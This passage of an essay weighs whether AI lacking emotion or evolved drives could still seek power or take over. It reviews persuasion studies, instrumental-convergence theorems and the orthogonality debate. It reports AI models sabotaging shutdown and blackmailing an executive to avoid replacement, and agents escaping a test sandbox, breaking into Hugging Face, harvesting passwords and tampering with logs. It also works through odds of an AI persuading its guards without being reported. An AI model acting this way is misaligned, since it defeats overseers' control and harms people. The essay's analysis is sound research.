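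| GEMOK-Blends | Which two emotions someone feels | 67% (180) | 85% | 1.1 |
| GECo Regulation | What to think when upset at work | 56% (149) | 86% | 3.1 |
| GECo Management | What to do about a colleague's or client's emotion | 45% (149) | 75% | 1.9 |

The people tested were mostly students, who may not be the best judges of how to handle an upset colleague. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, since several of the tests are available online. But that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the models' lead was as large on the GECo Regulation test, whose questions are under copyright, as on any other test.

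ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, which would be difficult for a system that had only memorised the answers. In total, 467 people took a new version and the matching original. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new versions, but scores on some tests differed widely between versions. People scored 93% on the new STEM and 69% on the original, but 47% on the new GEMOK-Blends and 68% on the original.

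The five tests cover understanding and managing emotions, but not perceiving them in a face or voice. They also supply all the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, whereas people in real situations have to think of the options themselves. In the GECo Regulation test, test-takers choose what they would think if, for example, their boss ignored their success and complained about their other work. The models' score of 86% reflects knowledge of what a level-headed person would think, but it isn't evidence that the models had any irritation to control.

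### Persuading strangers

Persuasion experiments come closer to what a takeover might require. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had no personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.31). In the published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), which covers 900 people, GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Those are odds of about 1.8 to 1 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.6).

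*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, in which language models gained little from exploiting knowledge of the person they were talking to. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with the models, for nine minutes on average. Tailoring the argument to the person added only about 0.4 points to the shift in opinion, on a 100-point scale. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was just told to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which gets people talking about their experiences, rely more on understanding the listener, and both did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

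*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled debaters. Participants discussed a policy by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned more if they did well.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
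|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The AI still beat the debaters by 4.1 points after they had practised against it and seen what it would have written in their place.

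The AI's lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' message length and speed. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The limit reduced that to about 12 claims. Across the experiments, the number of claims a persuader made predicted its success very well, while the number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor. People felt less understood by the limited AI, but their opinion of its arguments fell by almost twice as much.

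The AI seems to have beaten the experts mainly by producing more information, not by understanding people better. This helps the sceptic less than one might expect, because if a machine can out-argue a world champion by making a large number of claims, then persuasion requires less emotional intelligence than both sides have tended to assume, at least in a short conversation about policy.

### Getting people to act

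An AI that needed human help would have to change what people do as well as what they think. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI increased the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Of eight strategies, providing facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the techniques,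 including emotional appeals and getting people to plan when and how they would act, increased it by 23.7 points.

The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, but it got signatures mainly from people who already agreed. Recruiting helpers might therefore be easier than converting opponents. An AI could look for people who already sympathised with its real or stated goals and encourage them to act. But signing a petition involves very little effort or risk, and these results don't show whether the same people would break the law or risk their jobs.

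The effects on opinion also faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers resurveyed participants from the comparison with human experts, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

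### Influence campaigns outside the laboratory

The people in these experiments were taking part in paid surveys. In October 2026 OpenAI described two campaigns, one of Russian origin and one of Iranian, that had used ChatGPT to influence people who had not agreed to take part in anything.

The Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes another of their schemes. By their own account, the operators posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. At least one event took place. After a Polish news outlet reported on it, a far-right Polish politician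 in the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

Researchers rate such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far they spread. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI put the Russian campaign at 5 and had never before disrupted one at that level. OpenAI put the Iranian campaign at 4, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. They also produced batches of political comments, but OpenAI found little sign that many people engaged with them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. OpenAI placed the campaign of another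 think tank that praised Russia at the low end of level 3, and most of its posts got few views, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

The Peruvian scheme worked because somebody, apparently a person, understood how Poles feel about Bandera. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and asked it to help find events they could falsely take credit for. OpenAI could not confirm everything in the reports. The campaigns are therefore weak evidence about AI's own social skill, but they show that an operator can use employees who don't know whom they serve and editors who don't check who is writing, neither of which requires the operator to have a face or meet anyone.

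### From a shifted opinion to lasting influence

As far as the reports show, even the most successful of these campaigns got politicians to make public statements but did not gain lasting control over them. Unlike a survey participant, an official who could give an AI something important, such as access to a weapons system, has colleagues to consult and a career to lose, and will often hear from someone arguing the other side. The official may also trust people they have known for years more than a stranger who presents 37 facts. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their human persuaders were strangers too, and that people who already have their audience's trust might do better against an AI.

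How persuasive an AI needs to be also depends on how many people it has to persuade. A weak persuader can be dangerous if one person's mistake is enough. If it has a 5% chance of persuading each of the 20 people guarding it, it has a 64% chance of persuading at least one. But even a strong persuader can fail if several people have to agree. An AI with a 50% chance of persuading each member of a five-person committee has only a 3% chance of persuading all of them.

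The AI's chance of success is also lower than 64%, because a failed attempt can expose it. If it approaches the guards one at a time, and each guard who refuses has a 10% chance of reporting it, its chance of succeeding before anyone reports it is about 33%. Emotional intelligence would help the AI judge whom to approach and when to drop the subject, whereas knowing more facts would not.

More time with people might help the AI. The experiments measured one or a few conversations, but many people talk to the same chatbot every day, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain an effect or strengthen it. An assistant that had advised a minister well for two years would be familiar to the minister and would have a lot of information about the minister's worries. Emotional intelligence probably matters more in a relationship like that than in a nine-minute chat, but the experiments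 have not tested this.

### The "perfect psychopath"

Guillaume Thierry, a cognitive neuroscientist, thinks AI is dangerous partly because it has no emotions. In an essay on the website of Bangor University, where he works, he argues that a highly intelligent system without emotion, empathy or a moral compass would be "the perfect psychopath". He imagines giving a powerful AI the authority to solve the climate crisis. Since people cause pollution, the AI might decide to get rid of most of them, and it would lack the aversion to causing harm that could stop it.

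This could happen because the AI doesn't realise that its users want to survive the solution, or because it realises this and goes ahead anyway. A system that does well on the tests that Schlegel and colleagues used is unlikely to misunderstand people so badly. Thierry's worry is more convincing if the AI understands what its users want but doesn't care.

Research on psychopathy gives him some support. Blair proposed in 1995 that signs of distress in a victim normally make people stop an attack, and that psychopaths lack this response. But psychopaths also tend to be impulsive and selfish, and there is no obvious reason a machine without emotions would be either. Empathy is also an unreliable restraint. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that people feel empathy most for those close or similar to them, and that it can make them crueller to anyone they blame for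 a victim's suffering. People also refrain from harm out of principle, habit or fear of punishment. A machine could in theory follow a rule against killing without feeling anything for people.

Thierry fears AI because it lacks emotional intelligence, while the everyday sceptic dismisses the fear for the same reason. Both can be right if they mean different things by emotional intelligence. Lacking it in the performance sense makes a takeover harder, because a machine that can't read people will be worse at manipulating them. But a machine that lacks it in the inner sense feels nothing for people, so it has one less reason to hold back, which could make a takeover more likely.

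A machine that had emotional skill but no feelings would be the most worrying, and the evidence fits that machine better than the one the sceptic describes. Language models do well on written tests of emotional understanding and can out-persuade experts in text. Schlegel and colleagues note that their results do not address whether AI can feel *with* someone, and neither do the persuasion experiments. If the models feel nothing, that has not stopped them from doing well at these tasks, so their lack of feeling would offer little protection.

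Giving machines feelings would not necessarily make them safe, because they might then feel resentment as well as sympathy. People would be safer if a machine reliably acted with concern for them, whether or not it felt anything. A kind manner is poor evidence of such concern, since many swindlers have one. Better evidence would be how the machine acts when it could get what it wants by hurting someone and believes nobody will find out. This test assumes the machine wants something, and a lack of empathy would not explain why it did.

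## Can an AI seek power without human drives?

Ambition, fear and pride drive many people who seek power. Several well-known scientists argue that a machine would not have these motives because it did not evolve.

In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the fear of a robot uprising confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and it does not supply the goal. In humans it comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, because natural selection is competitive. An engineer could just as easily design a machine like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

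In *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador add evidence from animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight over access to females. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight. LeCun and Zador conclude that the pursuit of dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They also argue that AI systems did not need a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

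Hardly anyone in the debate denies that a creature can be clever without wanting to dominate others, and elephants are good evidence of this. Pinker's remark that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" is very close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom uses to argue that AI is dangerous. Pinker and Bostrom disagree about whether an AI that doesn't want power for its own sake would have some other reason to seek it.

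In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, gives a fuller account of what machines lack. An organism must keep taking in food and repairing itself, or it dies. Heylighen thinks values began with the difference between what helps this process and what threatens it. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. A language model does not make or repair its own parts. Data centre staff keep it supplied with electricity, and if the supply failed, the model would stop without doing anything to restore it. Its goals come from its users. Developers also select models for their usefulness, so Heylighen expects the models to flatter and obey people rather than compete with them.

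This seems right about a model that answers a question and then waits for the next one. But Heylighen is explaining where goals come from, and a borrowed goal can still give an agent reasons of its own to act. If a user tells an AI agent to keep a website running for a year, and the website will fail without the agent, then the agent has a reason to stay switched on for a year. (Heylighen rejects this step too, on grounds connected with the frame problem.)

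### Power as a means to something else

The usual answer to the sceptics comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. In a conference talk, later published as *AGI-08 Talk*, he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. Like the machine that counts the digits of pi, the robot has reason to acquire resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off. Omohundro said it will behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" if it is powerful enough and nobody has designed it carefully.

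The robot would also protect its goal. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them. The altered agent would work against what the original cared about, so the original has a strong reason to prevent the change.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thought the word misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people fill in a tax return because failing to would cause trouble and get in the way of nearly everything else they want, even though they feel no urge to do it. An AI could acquire computers for a similar reason, without feeling greed or even interest.

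The tax return example is a good answer to the claim that seeking power requires emotion. It also shows how different an AI's pursuit of power could be from a human lust for it. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself, so an AI might have no reason to preserve any particular copy as long as something with the same final goal carried on. Even an AI with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. One that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could use them to check its count again and again, if it had no better way to serve its goal.

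Bostrom also qualified the argument. An agent may find that more resources are not worth acquiring, particularly if it lacks the technology to use them or if rivals already hold them. He admitted that nobody fully understood how a superintelligence would reason if it suspected that others existed.

### What the agent has to understand

No real chess program has behaved like Omohundro's robot. Deep Blue searched through chess positions, which contained no information about its own power switch. A goal gives a system a reason to survive only if the system can represent the possibility of being switched off and plan to avoid it.

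The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made such requirements explicit in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). His argument concerns systems that meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
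- **Strategic awareness:** that model is accurate enough to represent what the system would gain from having power over people and its surroundings.

These conditions require some of the qualities that the everyday sceptic says machines lack, though only in the performance sense, and they do not mention emotion, ambition or consciousness. Strategic awareness is a kind of judgement, since it involves recognising which of many things would be worth acquiring. Outdoing the best scientists or hackers takes creativity. Emotional intelligence is closer to optional, because the system needs to excel at only some of the tasks, and one that was good enough at hacking might not have to persuade anybody.

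The planning condition is also easier to meet than it may seem. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney doubts that every very capable system must be an agent with goals, but expects people to build agents anyway, because a system that can carry out a complicated plan by itself can replace human labour. A language model is not much of an agent on its own, but developers can connect it to software that carries out its plans and reports the results back to it.

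### How many goals favour keeping options open?

Suppose an agent meets these conditions and we know nothing about what it wants. It can let someone switch it off, which leads only to outcome D, or it can stay on and then pick outcome A, B or C. If all 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes are equally likely, each outcome is the agent's favourite in six of them, so the favourite is A, B or C in 18. The agent therefore stays on three times in four, even though it places no value on staying on or on having a choice. If staying on gave it 99 outcomes to choose from, it would stay on 99 times in 100.

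Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which Thorstad explains and criticises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). The agent in their proof moves from state to state and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. In one example, it can shut down for good, enter a room on its left, or enter a room on its right with slightly more freedom of movement. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and shuffle them among the states, rather than assuming that all goals are equally likely. If the right-hand room offers the same pattern of possibilities as the left-hand one and something extra, at least as many shufflings favour going right as going left. By the same reasoning, at least as many favour entering either room as favour shutting down.

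Tarsney drops most of the assumptions about rewards and surroundings. His agents face uncertain results, so they choose between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. They pick the lottery with the highest average value by their own standards. On this account, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

Tarsney proves that if one situation offers every lottery over outcomes that another does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to prefer it. If the first situation also lets the agent push the probabilities at least a little further in every direction, the agent is practically certain to prefer it. Money and computing power come close to meeting this stronger condition, because they help with most goals. Survival usually qualifies too, since a destroyed agent is stuck with one lottery, which a surviving agent could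 typically get by doing nothing.

### Where power stops predicting behaviour

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, which makes them hard to compare. Tarsney shows that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

His proof works for any number of outcomes from three up. Suppose there are four, and an agent can choose either a veto or a boost. The veto lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The boost lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers the veto, which has an expected value of 1, to the boost, which has an expected value of 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 prefers the boost, because its expected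 value is 1/2 and the veto's is 1/3. To predict the choice, we would have to know whether the agent is satisfied by most of the outcomes or by only one.

Tarsney leaves open how often an agent would seek power if the attempt might fail. A rough calculation is possible if we assume that the agent values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1, and that failure is worth 0. The agent can accept one outcome for certain, or try to reach a position from which it can choose among n others. If the attempt fails with probability p, the chance that the agent makes it is (1 − p) × n/(n + 1):

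| Outcomes to choose from after success | No risk of failure | 20% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 60% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 72% | 45% |
| 99 | 99% | 79% | 49.5% |

Once gaining power would give the agent a few options, the risk of failure affects its choice more than the number of options does. An agent that is already sure of a good outcome has less reason to take that risk. If it values failure at 0, the best possible outcome at 1, and the outcome it is certain to get without trying at 0.9, it will refuse any attempt with more than a 10% risk of failure, however much power it could win.

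Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion without these numbers. For every agent he considers, absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is at least as good as any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. His results therefore predict most about an AI with a good chance of overpowering everyone else. They predict much less about an AI with many powerful rivals, because seeking power would be risky and might rule out something it wants, such as a quiet life. This makes the argument weaker for the AIs whose behaviour we can check than for those that could overpower everyone, which nobody has built yet.

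An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, which is the situation people who fear a takeover have in mind.

### From useful to catastrophic

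Thorstad separates three claims that many writers run together: that power is useful for a wide range of goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future. He uses money as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Very few people want to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail.

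It is hard to deny that power is useful, and it is plausible that agents will pursue it, at least where the choice is clear and the risk is low. The claim that this would lead to catastrophe has by far the weakest support, because the theorems about power-seeking concern goals drawn at random or shuffled, and no company chooses an AI's goals that way.

Thorstad illustrates the problem with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Swapping the values he gives to these two outcomes produces an agent that prefers robbery, but this does not mean he nearly became a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options means that most ways of reassigning his values favour some crime, without making him any more likely to commit one.

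The counting also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner's theorem favours going there. One might object that an intelligent agent would see that all these states are much the same as being off, and Thorstad has some sympathy with this. But if the objection is right, the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do. The four-outcome example has the same weakness. If we split D into three versions, the chance that the agent stays on falls from three in four to one in two.

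Training shapes an AI's goals, but imprecisely. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks broadly trained systems are much less likely to go so badly wrong. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

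This is good evidence that the model could predict what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about what such a model would do, because it gives up nothing by refusing in a hypothetical case. Thorstad has also found a gap in an argument, but he has not shown that a catastrophe is unlikely. As Tarsney points out, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power is more than enough to worry about.

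### Tests of shutdown and replacement

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group, tested how AI models respond to being shut down. It gave them a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then clarified in the instructions that shutting down took priority over the maths, and the models they tested stopped resisting. This suggests that the models had resisted mostly in order to finish the task. Palisade later reported that a few models still sometimes resisted after it clarified its own instructions.

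Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models by putting them in charge of email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure is weak evidence of how often they would do this in ordinary use. The models may also have suspected a test. In a follow-up, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said it believed the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it said it was being tested.

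### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. The test measured skill at attacking software, and the agents ran without many of the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways onto the internet, left messages for one another and searched other companies' systems for the test answers.

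*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which counted about 1,200 agents. Nearly everything the agents did served a test of 898 tasks in some way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any of the tasks. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the results, and even tried to tamper with logs.

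They did this because some of them had read that the scoring system would check how an agent had found its answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so breaking into another company did not raise the agents' scores. The agents were extremely persistent but had poor judgement.

OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about what would help them pass their own tasks and began collecting access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group. Agents also gained full administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Pinker had observed in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that no AI program had made a move toward taking over the lab. That is no longer quite true, although these agents were seeking test answers.

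Collecting widely useful passwords was power seeking, if power seeking means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about many different outcomes. It was also persistence at a task. Omohundro argued that persistence leads to power seeking in a capable enough agent, and in his 2008 talk he predicted that the chess robot would treat barriers as problems to solve and break into other machines. The agents didn't need to value power for its own sake to do any of this.

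The agents may have been repeating a habit from training rather than working out that access is useful. OpenAI reports that agents in an earlier training run increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that the training reinforced this behaviour. An agent that understood why access is useful could apply the same reasoning to other kinds of power, such as political influence, but a habit of breaking into computers might never extend that far.

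The incident gives much less support to the catastrophic claim. OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to prevent their shutdown or to keep what they had gained after the test ended. Some agents refused to take part, and one of them called the group's activity "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold.

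Still, the episode weakens Thorstad's argument, which relies on what models say about curing cancer. Several agents noted that their actions were probably unauthorised but carried on. One agent stopped because it thought it should not harm real systems, then resumed when another agent wrote "GO" and gave it six minutes. Its moral understanding was apparently sound, but it gave way under slight pressure. Heylighen expects language models to be submissive, and this agent was, but that offered no protection because it submitted to another agent.

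According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, and METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious cases and how training produced them.

### Motives learned from people

Pinker, LeCun and Zador all rely on the fact that machines did not evolve, but language models learn from the writing of people, who did. Heylighen accepts that models absorb human values this way. He regards these "acquired preferences" as mostly a good thing and says they lack the force of a living creature's needs. But people have also written a great deal about ambition, revenge and the fear of death, and many stories in which a computer resists being switched off. A model needs some grasp of those motives to predict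 how such a text continues, and later training may not stop it from acting on them.

Bostrom wrote in 2012 that an AI copied from a person's brain might inherit that person's motives, and could keep some of them even after becoming superintelligent. A language model is a much looser copy of humanity, so it is harder to predict what it would inherit.

Anthropic's blackmail experiment gives some support to the idea of inherited motives. Several models tried blackmail even when nothing in the story suggested that the model replacing them would have different goals. An AI that cared only about its task would have little reason to object to a more capable successor, whereas a person would object to losing the job, as would most computers in films. The experiment cannot rule out that the models were only playing the part the story seemed to call for, but the blackmail would harm the executive just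 as much if they were.

Resembling people could also make AI safer, since human writing is full of kindness, guilt and respect for rules. The agents that withdrew from the Hugging Face break-in gave ethical reasons, which they presumably learned from people. Omohundro's chess robot would have had no such scruples. But it would have wanted power only to help it play chess, whereas a machine that had picked up human ambition might want power even when its task did not require it.

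## Would an AI with good judgement reject a harmful goal?

A machine that had acquired human ambition might also have acquired the human ability to reconsider its goals. People sometimes give up a goal after asking whether it is worth having, and Deutsch's creative machine could do the same. If a superintelligence would reliably reject harmful goals this way, any AI intelligent enough to take over would choose not to, and its judgement would protect people.

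### One word in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give the most careful version of this idea. They set out the standard argument that AI is an existential risk, which has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. It seems to follow that a superintelligence could have a goal that was fatal to humanity, and that nobody could stop it. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if read charitably, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

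In the first premise, "intelligence" means general intelligence. Bostrom's superintelligence exceeds people at practically everything, so it resembles a human mind with more of the same abilities. In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a goal the agent already has. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that he took intelligence to be roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. The standard theory of rational choice works the same way. Someone supplies a utility function, which scores every possible outcome, and a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected score. The theory gives almost no guidance on when the agent should change the scores.

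An argument proves nothing if a word changes meaning partway through, so Müller and Cannon try each meaning of "intelligence" in both premises, starting with general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, particularly when two of them conflict, and sometimes they change a goal and act on the new one. Someone whose parents taught them to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether this was a good way to spend a life. An intellect that far exceeded ours should also be able to question its goals, so it is no longer obvious that it could have just any goal.

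This is less damaging than it looks, because an agent can reflect on a goal and still keep it. The two philosophers take the orthogonality thesis to deny any connection between intelligence and the ability to reflect. But Bostrom's thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent could have, and those could include a terrible goal that the agent has thought over. When the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert tested the Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg, all of them scored above average for intelligence, and Hermann Göring scored 138. An argument about risk requires only that some dangerous goals survive reflection.

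### The foot soldier and the general

Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo already has superhuman instrumental intelligence, but like Deep Blue it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account things outside the game, as Omohundro's chess robot does. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame, where the frame is whatever an agent treats as relevant to its problem. They regard this ability as a mark of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child may also widen the frame to include the point of the game, which is for both of them to enjoy it, and decide to lose.

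They compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier has orders and looks for good ways to carry them out. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose this battle to win the war. They think only an AI like the general could be an existential risk, and that such an AI could also question its goals.

The example of the general may instead support the view that an AI with good judgement could keep a harmful goal. The general changes her plans constantly, but always in order to win the war. Her job doesn't require her to ask whether her country should be fighting. She can take many more considerations into account without changing her final goal, which is the combination that worries Bostrom.

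Müller and Cannon press their point with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary Go program with instrumental superintelligence. They think that people who fear such a program expect it to have some thoughts but not others. Here are four of each:

| Thoughts the program could have | Thoughts it supposedly could not have |
|---|---|
| If I rob a bank, I can bribe my opponent to lose. | It is more honourable to win by playing better. |
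| I can't win if someone switches me off. | I am responsible for what I do. |
| Dominating the world would improve my chances. | Dominating the world might violate people's rights. |
| Killing everyone would improve them further. | Some things matter more than winning at Go. |

They ask why a program that can work out everything on the left would not also work out everything on the right. The line between the two seems arbitrary.

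### Two assumptions that might explain the line

One possible explanation is relativism about values, the view that every goal is as good as every other. Reflection would then have nothing to discover, and people who think they are reflecting on their goals would be mistaken. The orthogonality thesis would still hold, even for general intelligence. Müller and Cannon object that anyone who relies on relativism can call human extinction bad only by their own standards, and could not discuss the matter with someone whose standards differ. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this a straw man in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He says that he is highly sceptical about objective moral truth but argues about ethics almost every day.

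The other possible explanation is that the AI understands that it ought to behave differently but isn't motivated to. Philosophers disagree about whether this can happen. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motivation to act on it, whereas Hume thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Müller and Cannon ask whether an AI without motivation could be superintelligent, and whether it would be a danger to anybody. But this explanation only requires the AI to lack *moral* motivation. It could still be strongly motivated to win at Go, just as a swindler can know that fraud is wrong and still want the money.

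They conclude that nobody has yet produced a sound argument from superintelligence to existential risk, but not that AI is safe. They think highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people design or use it badly, and they accept that they may have made a mistake.

### Judging a new goal by the present one

Häggström replies that the argument for existential risk needs only instrumental intelligence. He starts from four possibilities that his opponents list and reject: an intelligent AI might be unable to reflect on its goals, might be able to but never do so, might reflect but never revise them, or might revise them but not act on the new ones. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do whatever people can. He also agrees that it would act on a revised goal, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. It is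 unclear how often it would reflect, but people do so more than other animals, so perhaps a superintelligence would do so more than people.

His main argument is that an AI that reflected on its final goal would rarely change it. An AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might be prompted to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To answer, it needs a standard for "better", and because it has not changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

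In some cases, a machine would still change its goal. In one of his examples, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems can read the paperclip maker's code. The AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the same goal. If the machine agrees, it will get 10^17 paperclips, a heap as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. Switching leads to more paperclips than refusing, so the machine rewrites its goal, and its reasons for doing so come entirely from the goal it had before.

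Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal, since people can. But if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the claim that it would be bad is false, and a more intelligent program is less likely to believe false claims. The program could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, but this would give it no reason to stop, because it doesn't care about them.

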